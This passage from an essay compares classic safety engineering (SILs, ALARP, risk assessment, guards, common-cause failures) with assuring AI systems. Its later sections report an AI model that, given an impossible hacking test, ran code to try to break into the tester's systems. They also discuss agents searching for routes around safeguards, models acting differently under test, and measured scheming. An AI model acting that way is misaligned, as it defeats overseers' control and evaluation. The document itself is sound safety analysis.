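| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |

Suppose a developer gives a language model a million test prompts and gets no dangerous answers. The rate of dangerous answers is then at most 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. If users send the model a billion prompts a day, it could still give up to 3,000 dangerous answers a day, though the true number may be zero.

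For a single hospital, the same result would be excellent. If its emergency department sees 50,000 patients a year and the model assesses each one once, a rate of 3 in a million means about one dangerous answer every seven years. A developer and a deployer can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same test. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale, and a deployer that looks only at its own traffic won't notice this.

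With more tests, the developer could lower the bound to one dangerous answer a day. It would need to run 3 billion prompts without getting a dangerous answer, which is only three days' worth of its users' traffic. In this respect AI is easier to test than an aircraft. But somebody also has to decide whether each answer is dangerous. At a minute per answer, this would take about 25,000 working years.

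A second AI model could judge the answers, but the result then depends on which dangerous answers it misses. If it misses one in ten at random, a million apparently clean prompts give an upper bound of 3.3 dangerous answers in a million instead of 3. But if it consistently misses one kind of dangerous answer, perhaps because it shares training data with the model under test, the test puts no upper bound on how often that kind occurs.

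### Whether tests resemble use

The calculation also assumes that the test prompts are representative of what users will send. Littlewood and Strigini said their own methods depended on this condition, and they knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. For example, a hospital would learn almost nothing about a system's reliability in triage from a million prompts written by a retailer's copywriters, even if none of them produced a failure.

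A hospital can at least sample what its own patients write, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no stable population to sample, because people keep finding new uses for the model. Some of them also want it to misbehave. A prompt that gets past the safeguards may be so odd that it would never turn up in a million random tests, but once somebody posts it online, thousands of people can use it the same day. The failure rate then depends on what attackers know, which testers can't measure by sampling ordinary traffic. A model that can detect tests may also behave differently in them, even when the prompts are realistic.

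Daniels and Tudor, who both work in software safety, think the calculation is unsafe even for ordinary programs because it assumes that the probability of failure stays the same from one run to the next. In one of their examples, each run of a program adds 1 to a counter that can't go higher than 65,535. The program works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. In another, a program that mishandles leap days starts on 1 March 2016, runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, and then fails on 29 February 2020.

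Language models have a similar problem in long conversations, because each answer depends on what came before. Testing a model on a million single questions reveals little about how it will respond in the hundredth exchange with a distressed user. Daniels and Tudor add that the software must not change during the test. If testers find a failure and fix it, they must restart the count unless they can show that the fix doesn't affect the earlier results. A developer who retrains a model after every bad answer may therefore have run many tests, but very few on the version it releases.

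### The same problem before AI

Two 1993 papers, one by Littlewood and Strigini and the other by Butler and Finelli of NASA, showed that testing could not establish the very low failure rates that people wanted from ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Engineers testing a single copy would wait 1.1 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

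Littlewood and Strigini got a similar result by a different method. They found that someone who has watched a program run without a failure, and has no other reason to trust it, should give it an even chance of running for as long again. Someone who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first watch a billion of them. Other evidence can help, but if the test is much shorter than the target, nearly all the confidence has to come from that evidence. In one of their examples, an engineer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but is willing to test for only 1,000, must essentially believe in the million hours before starting.

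One shortcut engineers had hoped for was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for flight after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

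Progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. If a million copies of the program run at once, such a fault will cause an error somewhere about every two days. AI developers who patch a model each time somebody breaks it can expect the same pattern, and popular models run on a similar scale.

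Another shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli calculate that if the failures aren't independent, a system that runs once a second could fail as often as once in 100 hours. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already tested whether such failures are independent by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

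Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers were in "a terrible bind" because they wanted to use computers where lives were at stake but had no feasible way to show that the computers met the requirements.

### Rigour instead of a number

The profession's main answer was to regulate how people build software instead of trying to measure how often it fails. Daniels and Tudor point out that the aviation standard DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to software that meets one of its levels. The military standard MIL-STD-882E likewise calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine (quoted on the website of LDRA, a supplier of software testing tools). It relies instead on a "level of rigor", which Whitford (2015) describes in *Software Safety Functionality Hazard Assessment* as the depth and breadth of analysis and verification that developers need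 for sufficient confidence.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that a good development process is only weak evidence of a good product. If a company's method has produced ultra-reliable software *n* times out of *n*, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12. Most companies can't even show that their earlier products were ultra-reliable.

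Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found their earlier message still valid. They called it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what compliance with a SIL's recommended practices proves about a system. Cheap computing had made much longer tests possible, but longer tests made it more important that the test equipment and the method of judging the results were trustworthy. Requirements had also become stricter. The target for the protection system of a proposed British reactor was one failure in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the target for Sizewell B two decades earlier.

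Aviation's record suggests that rigour works much better than anyone could prove in advance. Bloomfield and Rushby find no modern aircraft accident that came from a failure to verify a system against its specification. Yet nobody could demonstrate a one-in-a-billion failure rate for flight software, so AI researchers can't dismiss safety engineering just because nobody can demonstrate that rate for a language model.

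But aviation developers could make up for the missing number by writing a specification, reading the code and checking one against the other. Much of that process does not transfer to a model that has learned its behaviour from data. Bloomfield and Rushby say the methods left for such models, including random testing and red-teaming, provide very low confidence. They also say AI developers cannot close the gap by applying the same methods more diligently, because critical systems need different methods from everyday ones.

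Littlewood and Strigini say that people in this position can use the system with limited confidence that it meets its safety requirements, decide not to use it, or set a less demanding requirement. They think the last option should be an openly political decision about acceptable risk, so that nobody has to overstate the technical evidence. An engineer who makes the restriction claim would add that many AI companies have taken the first option without telling the public.

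Leveson goes further than the process-based standards, since STAMP measures risk by the strength of the controls. For the hospital's medicine agent, a pharmacist who sees only the agent's own summary is a weaker control than software that holds repeat doses until there is a new kidney test. Analysts can see this difference from the design, before running any prompts.

This is an advantage for AI, where designs are available long before failure statistics. The approach works less well when a hospital has to choose between two imperfect controls, or decide whether the ones it has are strong enough. Those decisions raise the question of how often the pharmacist misses an error, which is a question about probability. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about engineers who refuse to attach probabilities to software. Some of those engineers want stricter practices and others defend the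 current ones, but they can't settle their disagreement without arguing about which practices would make accidents rarer.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Khlaaf concedes that determining the probability of AI failures is an open problem, which she leaves to future methods that may have to draw on fields from machine learning to social science. Yet her procedure needs a frequency for every hazard, and until better methods exist, a team has to estimate it by judgement. That estimate can help the team decide what to fix first, but it can't establish that the remaining risk is low enough.

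Bloomfield and Rushby call how much risk is tolerable a social and political issue that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. They report one judgement that deaths caused by self-driving cars are 100 times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers. A risky alternative can also justify a lower standard. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that human surgeons make enough mistakes that even a moderately dependable surgical robot would reduce the risk in many cases. A hospital could make the same argument for AI triage, provided it knew how often its nurses get triage wrong.

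British safety regulation relies on the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The organisation responsible must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Suppose a safeguard would lower the chance of a death from 2 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 1,000, and the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million. The safeguard is worth £2,000 a year. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than ten times the benefit, the company has to install it unless it costs more than £20,000 a year. (All these figures are invented.)

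Feakins, Habli and Morgan apply the principle to advanced AI in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They concede that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They say ALARP eases this problem because a developer may still release the model if the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

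This doesn't work if the severity really is infinite. Any reduction in the probability of an infinite harm, however small, has an infinite expected benefit. No finite cost is disproportionate to that, so the developer could never stop adding safeguards. If not releasing the model would remove the risk, ALARP would require the developer not to release it, however much profit it lost. The calculation would also give the same infinite risk for a 1 in 10 chance of extinction as for a 1 in a trillion chance, so it couldn't help anyone choose between two designs. And if the developer replied that its model might prevent some other existential catastrophe, the expected benefit of releasing it would be infinite too, and the calculation couldn't be used to weigh one against the other.

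ALARP can still be applied if the harm is treated as enormous but finite, such as the deaths of all 8 billion people now alive, leaving out future generations. A safeguard that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would then prevent 8,000 deaths on average. At £2 million per death prevented, it would be worth £16 billion even before allowing for gross disproportion, so ALARP could require very large spending. But this calculation depends on how much the safeguard lowers the chance of extinction, and nobody knows how to measure whether that is one in a million, one in a thousand or nothing.

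A regulator could instead set a maximum probability of catastrophe that no benefit can justify exceeding. This avoids putting a price on extinction, but someone still has to estimate the probability. ALARP is more useful where no such estimate is needed. If a cheap safeguard plausibly reduces a catastrophic risk and has no serious drawbacks, a developer who leaves it out has not done what is reasonably practicable. An inspector could conclude this without knowing whether the original risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

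Feakins and colleagues also compare SILs with the levels in AI companies' own policies, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. They think equivalent industry standards could make the companies' reasoning clearer, though they note long-standing reservations about SILs. Engineers derive a SIL from a risk assessment, and it specifies how reliably a safety function must work. The AI levels resemble SILs only to a limited extent, because they outline the capabilities developers must safeguard against but do not always specify how often a safeguard may fail.

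Feakins and colleagues give an example of a measured reduction that shows how far apart the two fields still are. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that a training method could reduce scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended goals, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. Engineers expect about the same tenfold reduction from a protective function at the bottom of SIL 1, the least demanding level.

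### Adapting probabilistic risk assessment

Other researchers have tried to produce the missing estimates. In probabilistic risk assessment, which gained prominence during the Apollo programme, engineers trace the sequences of events that could lead to a disaster and calculate how likely each sequence is. In a simplified reactor, a cooling pipe might break once in 1,000 years, the main pump might then fail one time in 100, and the backup pump might also fail one time in 100. This sequence would damage the core once in 10 million years. Engineers then add up the likelihoods of all the sequences they have found. The method suits rare disasters because engineers can estimate the probability of each step even if the whole sequence has never happened.

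*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of the method for general-purpose models. Assessors trace how the model's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects and what its surroundings allow it to do could each lead to harm in society. They also work backwards from possible harms to their causes. For every pathway they estimate likelihood and severity, and record their evidence and assumptions. They use results from benchmarks and red-teaming, which developers often leave unconnected, as evidence for particular steps. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

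Because there is so little historical data, assessors choose a band, such as an order of magnitude, instead of a precise probability. A band reflects their uncertainty more honestly than a single figure, but the uncertainty grows quickly when they combine steps. If a pathway has three steps, each with a probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the probability of the whole pathway is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, a range that might include both intolerable and acceptable risks.

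Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that engineers cannot divide a neural network into parts and combine their known failure rates, as they can with a power grid's generators, lines and breakers. AI systems can also "actively generate novel failure paths" that standard diagrams of event sequences omit. They compare analysing such a system to modelling a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while running.

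The medicine agent's message to a nurse was a path of this kind. Analysts could correctly calculate the chance that the ordering software, the pharmacist and the nurse all miss the same dangerous order, but the figure would not cover a request that bypasses the software and the pharmacist. Unlike a broken pump, an AI system that pursues a goal may in effect look for a way around its safeguards, even if it has no intention of causing harm.

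Researchers who examined advanced AI in 2026 were cautious about quantifying its risks. Feakins, Habli and Morgan expect many of safety engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly on systems that are highly uncertain and don't always behave the same way. Carlucci and colleagues declined even to rank the hazards they found.

Even an incomplete assessment can support some decisions, because a missing pathway can only make the estimated total risk too low. If assessors have good evidence for the pathways they found, and those alone add up to an intolerable risk, the developer has enough reason to hold the model back or change it. A low total is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the most important pathway may be missing. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample margin for unforeseen risks, but developers have no failure data from which to calculate its size.

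## Verifying learned software and adding independent safeguards

Engineers of ordinary critical software lack failure data too. They gain confidence by reading the program and checking that each part does what some requirement calls for, and nothing else. The hospital's ordering software, for example, had to hold each repeat dose of gentamicin until the record contained an acceptable kidney test taken since the previous dose. A programmer can turn this requirement into a few lines of code that compare two dates and check a result against a limit. Engineers then record which lines carry out the requirement and which tests exercise them, so that a reviewer can trace from the requirement to the code and tests, or from a line of code back to its requirement. A line with no requirement may do something that nobody has analysed.

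Several kinds of check build on these links. In a code review, another engineer reads the program. Static analysis tools examine it without running it, and might find a way for an order to skip the comparison. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that no input can release the dose without the comparison. The stricter levels of standards such as IEC 61508 and DO-178C require more of these checks, and more independence between the people who write a program and those who check it. Bloomfield and Rushby call the methods behind aviation's excellent record "quite elementary". They are mostly reviews, static analysis and tests, with very little formal verification. The industry knows how to do this work, though it is slow and expensive.

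Tests have a smaller role in this than outsiders might expect. In a LinkedIn post reproduced on a website of notes on AI safety, Koopman writes, "We don't test to assure safety." Engineers test to find out whether their process was as good as they thought.

### What training leaves out

Suppose the hospital relied on its medicine agent, instead of the ordering software, to enforce the gentamicin rule. The developers could put the rule in the agent's instructions and train it on thousands of examples. They would then have the training code and a file of billions of numbers. A reviewer could check the code, but couldn't identify which numbers make the agent withhold the dose. The agent might pass every test and still release a dose when a laboratory reports the result in an unusual format.

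Khlaaf concedes that a model's design doesn't determine what it learns. She argues that even adequate formal methods would not be enough, because they depend on engineers being able to determine what a system does by how they design and build it. Rigorously following the techniques in IEC 61508 would therefore not reduce the chance of failure far enough. Khlaaf has pressed the charge of neglect harder than any other engineer, but her argument here comes close to denying the strong claim.

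Khlaaf would extend verification to "data lineage", the history of the data that went into a model. If the agent misreads one laboratory's results, that history could show whether its training data included that laboratory's format, but not what the agent learned from the formats that were included. She also wants developers to keep applying the old techniques to the conventional code around a model, where an ordinary bug can do a lot of damage. In one case she cites, an error that produced "not a number" instead of a value caused uncontrolled acceleration.

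Randomness is only part of what makes learned software hard to verify, though people often blame it. Chambers (2023), in *AI and the virtuous test Oracle*, reproduces an exchange from the system safety mailing list in which Bertrand Ricque, a safety standards expert at the aerospace company Safran, wrote that a trained neural network always gives the same output for the same input. Many language models generate words partly at random, but developers can largely switch that off. Koopman and Wagner, in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, list tests that engineers can't repeat and requirements that exist only implicitly in the training data as separate problems. Removing the randomness makes the tests repeatable, but the requirements are still only implicit in the data.

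Some AI researchers hope to bring back proof in a different form. In "guaranteed safe" AI, developers would write a formal safety specification and a model of the world, and a verifier would establish that the AI system meets the specification. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this an exception to the weak methods they see elsewhere, but they find only three of their eight steps in it. Hazard analysis and checking that the requirements cover every hazard are missing or at best implicit, and these are among the steps where modern aircraft accidents originate. A more basic difficulty with triage is that the hospital would hardly need a learned model if engineers could formally specify which patients are urgent. They could still specify narrower rules, such as that no patient with a listed danger sign may go into the non-urgent queue.

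### Engineers who question requirements

Training also removes some people from the process. Koopman makes this point in a post about a story, which the US Air Force denied, that an AI drone had "killed" its operator in a simulation. Engineers who design and build a system push back on requirements that seem ambiguous or likely to turn out badly, he points out, and that check is lost if a training process does the detailed design instead.

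On episode 514 of the podcast *Embedded*, about his latest book, Koopman gives an example of what such an engineer might catch. Some rental scooters have thrown their riders by braking suddenly. Koopman guesses that the scooter has to stop if the rider hasn't paid, and that no requirement limits how hard it may brake at speed. Code that met the requirements perfectly would still throw the rider. A programmer writing the brake command might well ask what happens if the scooter is moving, but a training process that rewarded stopping unpaid scooters would just produce a scooter that stops, however fast it was going.

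Developers of learned systems still make choices that someone can question, such as what to reward and which examples to include. Koopman also admits that many badly run projects discourage engineers from objecting. But requirements are already the weak point in aviation, even though engineers there read them line by line, so losing that check is risky.

### Safe use of AI instead of safe AI

If engineers can't verify the learned part, they can try to make the system safe without trusting that part. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) propose this in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They say that as AI makes up more of a system, attention tends to shift from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", when the focus should be on safe use. They call aligning opaque models an intractable problem. They recommend that engineers treat the model as an untrusted black box and surround it with external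 checks, or guards, built where possible from verifiable conventional software.

The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but does not certify software separately from the aircraft it belongs to. Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of guards or layered defences in the AI safety frameworks of companies and governments in 2024. The usual remedy was to adjust the model itself, which they compared to a fox guarding the henhouse.

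Guards are much older than machine learning. In the 1970s Chambers worked on computer control of chemical reactors, where a separate safety authority wrote the "abort" code. This code detected well-established dangerous states and moved the reactor to a safe one, usually by shutting it down. It overrode the control software, which another team had written. He remembers it as primitive but very effective.

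The same idea works on a learned controller. Slides by Thomas (2024) describe flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft whose AI agents had learned to fly in simulation. The aircraft clipped any command outside set limits, and disabled the agent if the aircraft's speed or altitude left the allowed range. The agent was also supposed to disable itself, and a remote pilot could switch it off at any time. Engineers can test the clipping and the altitude limit without knowing how the agent makes decisions.

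How reliable a guard must be depends on the model's error rate. Ricque wrote in 2023 that he saw no AI in cars with an error rate better than about 1 in 300, and wanted to wait for rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 million before discussing whether they were acceptable. If every error is dangerous and the guard's misses are independent of the model's errors, getting from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100,000 requires a guard that misses no more than 1 error in 333. That is within SIL 2 and feasible for conventional engineering. Reaching 1 in 100 million requires a guard that misses no more than 1 error in 333,000, which is beyond SIL 4. Models have changed since 2023, but the same calculation works for any error rate.

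### From perception to everything

Bloomfield and Rushby place AI systems on a continuum, and their answer gets harder to apply as the AI does more. Systems such as self-driving cars are at one end, with AI handling perception and conventional engineering doing much of the rest. A conventional guard can stop such a car from exceeding a set speed, but even here it can't detect whether the model has missed a pedestrian, because that takes perception too. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore allow guards that use AI, provided the AI differs from the one it checks. Cars can also move along the continuum. In 2023, Chambers cited Elon Musk's prediction that a neural network would soon control Teslas in place of code.

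The next group is systems that people build with AI's help for one purpose, such as logistics. Because the purpose is known, engineers can identify the hazards and work out how dependable each part must be. The output may also be easier to check than to produce. Finding a good delivery plan for 500 parcels is hard, but a short program can confirm that every parcel is on a lorry and no lorry is overloaded.

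Some products consist of little more than a language model in a wrapper. Their developers often expect to put the protections inside the model, through further training or careful instructions. Bloomfield and Rushby expect this to leave gaps, because a language model has a vast number of defects that each show up only rarely. They think such a product can't be dependable without external checks, and that these checks will probably involve more AI.

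General agents that can do almost anything a person does at a computer are the extreme case. It is hard to specify what a correct result is for them, and therefore hard to write a guard that recognises a wrong one. A system that works well can also cause harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Bloomfield and Rushby did not design their approach for AI more capable than this. In October 2025 they considered superintelligence remote, and thought the response to existential threats would have to come from outside the system.

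The hospital's medicine agent has a single purpose, like the systems in the second group, but uses a language model, like those in the third. A simple guard can block ten times the normal dose of a drug, but it can't detect a normal dose of the wrong drug unless somebody has written a rule for that combination of drug and patient. The reactor's abort code worked because instruments could measure the dangerous states. Chambers wanted to extend the idea to a separate AI "capable of recognising evil", which no instrument can measure.

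A guard also needs a safe action to take when it detects a problem. A chemical reactor can usually shut down safely, but if a car stops suddenly on a motorway because its software has misclassified a shadow as a pram, the lorry behind may hit it. Withholding a drug can kill a patient, as can giving the wrong one. Engineers therefore have to analyse the guard's commands for hazards, as they would any other controller's.

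This makes the contrast between safe use and safe AI less sharp than it is in Bloomfield and Rushby's slogan. If only another model can judge a model's output, someone has to make that second model trustworthy, which is the problem they wanted to avoid. The problem may be easier for a checker, since recognising a bad answer is often easier than producing a good one. But they ask for research into AI-based checkers and don't point to any that already work. Their case is strong for cars and logistics, but much weaker for the general agents that many AI researchers worry about.

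### When safeguards fail together

Imperfect safeguards can be powerful together if they fail on different cases. Suppose the hospital puts two safeguards behind its agent, and each misses 1 dangerous order in 100. If the misses are independent, both safeguards will miss only 1 dangerous order in 10,000, as with the two relief valves.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's misses have a cause that defeats both, such as a wrong weight in the patient's record. Out of a million dangerous orders, each safeguard misses 10,000, including the same 1,000 because of the shared cause. Each misses another 9,000 for reasons of its own, and about 81 of those coincide by chance (0.009 × 0.009 × 1,000,000). In total, about 1,081 orders get past both safeguards, or 1 in 925.

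So the pair fails nearly 11 times as often as it would if the two safeguards were fully independent, even though nine tenths of the misses are independent. A third safeguard with the same weakness would barely help, because all three together would still miss about 1 in 1,000. Three fully independent safeguards would miss 1 in a million. The hospital would do better to have a nurse weigh the patient again than to buy another safeguard that reads the same record.

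Engineers call these common-cause failures, and they can be hard to see on a diagram. Koopman's example on Embedded is the DC-10 airliner, whose three separate lines to the control surfaces all ran together. When a badly secured cargo hatch opened in flight, the cabin floor collapsed and cut all three. He also describes riding in a robotaxi and then finding that its emergency stop button was wired into the same computer that drove the car. If that computer froze, the button might do nothing. He has heard that the company fixed it.

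An AI monitor trained like the model it watches is independent of it for some causes of failure but not others. A second copy of the medicine agent's model, told to check each order, may well catch a misplaced decimal point. But if the model wrongly learned from its training data that a drug is safe for patients with failing kidneys, the copy will probably approve the order for the same reason. Another company's model may help, though both companies could have trained on the same mistaken web pages. Giving the monitor results directly from the laboratory prevents errors in the agent's summary from misleading it, but doesn't correct medical errors that both models learned.

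Bloomfield and Rushby want AI-based checkers to be both diverse and "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". The second condition seems too strict when the checker is one of several safeguards. If one in 1,000 of an agent's orders is dangerous, and a mediocre checker misses one in ten of those, the rate of undetected dangerous orders falls to 1 in 10,000. The checker's usefulness depends on how often it misses the errors this agent makes, and its score on a general test may be a poor guide to that. A very accurate checker that shares the agent's blind spots could be less useful than a mediocre one that doesn't. The reliability condition makes more sense where the checker is the only safeguard against an accident.

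Measuring the overlap is hard. By the 3/*n* rule, to show with 95% confidence that the two safeguards together miss no more than 1 in 10,000 dangerous orders, the hospital would need about 30,000 such orders, none of which got past both. It could invent dangerous orders, but these would be the kinds its staff had already thought of. In practice, anyone who multiplies two miss rates is assuming that the safeguards fail independently.

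Adding a person to check the monitor's alarms brings another problem, because most of the alarms may be false. Suppose the agent places 1,000 orders a day, 1 in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor wrongly flags 1 safe order in 100. The pharmacist gets about ten false alarms a day and a real one every ten days, a ratio of about 100 to 1. Koopman says people are terrible at supervising automation, and gives the example of a driver whose car has stopped at 1,000 red lights and who isn't ready when it runs the next. He worries less about pilots and doctors who have training, backups and a thoughtfully designed system. Without these, the supervisor may become a "moral crumple zone", blamed when the machine fails.

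### New standards for AI

Engineers have been writing new standards for learned software. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, found no widely accepted engineering framework for showing that a safety-critical system with machine learning was safe. All three worked at DENSO, which makes car parts, and one also worked at a university.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, was a first step. Among other methods, it lists an FMEA "at the process level", according to *Introducing The ML FMEA*, a page by the self-driving truck developer Torc. Engineers would examine how data collection, labelling and training could each go wrong. This is a sensible use of an old method, because the training process has separate steps even if the trained model doesn't have separate parts. But Torc found little guidance in the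 report on how to carry out this kind of FMEA.

Road vehicles have the most specific rules. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of machine learning in cars. LDRA's *Mitigating AI/ML Risks in Safety-Critical Software* places it alongside the existing car standards and recommends keeping AI components separate from the conventional software that receives their outputs. This arrangement is much the same as Bloomfield and Rushby's. UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles that Koopman helped create, also covers machine learning. According to Torc's summary, developers must argue that their checks follow best practice, that their data is acceptable, and that the model is acceptably robust when the data varies. The developer and the assessor must largely decide what counts as acceptable.

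The existence of these documents counts against the strong claim. A defender could reply that standards bodies often adapt general rules to a particular industry, as when they derived ISO 26262 for cars from IEC 61508, and that nobody concluded from this that the general rules had failed. This is a fair point about the principles. But carmakers could meet ISO 26262 with reviews, static analysis and tests that already worked on their software, while developers of learned systems must produce evidence with methods that are still immature.

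Specialists disagree about how much must be added to existing safety methods. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues write that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes" but that engineers must supplement them, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) goes further, concluding that integrating machine learning safely into physical systems requires "a new engineering discipline". Safety engineers would have to accept what is distinctive about machine learning, and machine-learning researchers to think about whole systems. The AI researcher Thomas Dietterich also calls for a new methodology. His *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025) explains that training is not guaranteed to produce a model that meets the safety requirements.

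These positions are closer than they sound, since all three keep hazard analysis and the older process around the learned part. All three fit the adaptation claim but differ over how much adaptation is needed. None of them justifies an AI company ignoring the existing standards while it waits for better ones. Jonathan How, an MIT engineering professor, says in the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high-stakes settings* that guidance on machine learning has improved a lot but is still inadequate for what is coming.

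Most of this work also concerns physical systems. The National Academies committee focused on systems such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid rather than chatbots. A carmaker can therefore consult several documents on how to argue that a learned pedestrian detector is safe enough, but the developer of a general agent has much less guidance, even though general agents are the hardest systems to specify and safeguard.

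## AI systems that pursue goals and recognise tests

A general AI agent working towards a goal may also look for a way around the device that engineers installed to catch its failures, because getting past a safeguard can be a step towards finishing its task. A relief valve can stick, but it won't try to get around its backup. This difference is the strongest reply AI researchers have to the claim that existing methods suffice.

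The reply requires only that the system keep trying other routes when the first one fails, not that it be conscious or hostile. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, once set up a hacking test incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. One model tried to cheat so persistently that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

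Wisakanto and colleagues call this property "strategic depth". It is one of their reasons for thinking that standard failure-rate calculations are not enough for AI.

An invented example shows how much difference searching makes. Suppose there are 100 possible paths around a safeguard, and each has an independent 1% chance of being open. A random fault that takes one of these paths gets through 1% of the time. A system that tries all of them has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one open. To reduce this to 1%, engineers would have to cut each path's chance of being open to about 1 in 10,000, or eliminate all the paths but one. If they had tested the safeguard only against random faults, they would think it was already good enough.

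### Lessons from engineers who get one attempt

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, alignment researcher Steven Byrnes asks how much of traditional practice still works given this problem. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that could do the work of the most capable people. From 2015 to 2021, Byrnes was a physicist at an engineering firm where his colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He did not do this work himself and doesn't claim to be an expert in it.

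He was answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had said that people worried about AI had rejected other fields' safety practices wholesale, and had called this "one of the dumbest mistakes" smart people had ever made. Achiam wanted AI researchers to write hundreds of pages of specifications, with error tolerances for each application.

Byrnes's colleagues did have such specifications. They knew exactly what a device had to do and what heat, vibration and adversaries it had to withstand, and they could predict its performance from the tolerances of its parts. They compared many test measurements with these predictions, because a mismatch could reveal something they had overlooked even if the device passed. AI developers seldom have such a prediction to compare with a benchmark score.

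Byrnes doesn't think anyone could write the specification for an AGI. His example is an AGI that founds and runs an innovative company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody, including Bezos, could have specified how to run a cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist yet. An AGI like this would be valuable because it could do things nobody knew how to specify.

An engineer might reply that a specification need only cover what the system must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes answers that a capable system that follows the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If developers could make the system follow the spirit of the list, "Don't do bad things" would be enough, but nobody knows how to do that reliably.

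This is a good argument against relying on rules that the AI system itself has to obey, but it is weaker against constraints that something else enforces, like those on the hospital's medicine agent. One commenter on the essay cited Leveson's methods, which require engineers to specify the outcomes they don't want instead of everything the system should do. But an agent that runs a company has to spend money, hire people and sign contracts, and whatever enforces its constraints would have to distinguish good contracts from bad ones.

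Leveson's model, STAMP, describes levels of control from regulators down to operators. It also fits the organisation around an AI system better than the inside of the system. Researchers have found some levels inside neural networks. In an image classifier, early layers detect edges and later ones detect dogs' faces. But researchers have no general way to describe the levels inside an advanced AI model, let alone control them. STAMP can therefore help a government design a rule that developers must report dangerous new capabilities to a committee, but it offers little guidance on how to train an AI model that tries to do what its operator wants. If alignment researchers could produce such a model, people at the higher levels of control would have a component they could rely on.

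Byrnes wants to keep the engineers' standard of evidence. The solar probe's sensor had to work on its first trip into conditions that nobody could fully reproduce on Earth, and it did, because the team understood it well enough to predict how it would behave there. Developers likewise couldn't safely test an AGI in the situation that matters most, when it has a real chance to take power, and they might not get a second attempt. He calls the engineers' practices "the bare minimum" for such a task. He doesn't know how to apply them to an AGI, though he suspects that the specification would have to describe its motives instead of its actions. He also thinks, and Khlaaf largely agrees, that AI companies lack the ability, culture and time to do this work, and mostly don't want to.

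One reader suggested a more modest aim, such as making a model resist certain kinds of hacking 99.99% of the time. Byrnes replied that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail on a cold, wet road at high speed. This is a fair warning about AGI, but many current products do operate in fairly controlled conditions. Another commenter noted that companies already write long specifications for how their chatbots should handle requests such as those for medical advice or help with weapons. A hospital should still specify what its medicine agent may order, even though nobody can write a specification for an artificial Bezos.

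### People and attackers as precedents

Safety engineers can point out that their systems have always included people, who have their own goals and often get around safeguards. Leveson recounts that economic pressure led the operators of the chemical plant in Bhopal, India, to turn off protective features such as refrigeration. At BP's Texas City refinery, managers tolerated serious departures from safe procedures and discouraged staff from reporting problems.

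Engineers also plan for people who intend harm. Leveson notes that STPA treats intentional and unintentional causes of loss alike. The analysis should therefore include an agent that gets around its safeguards, whether it is confused or deceptive.

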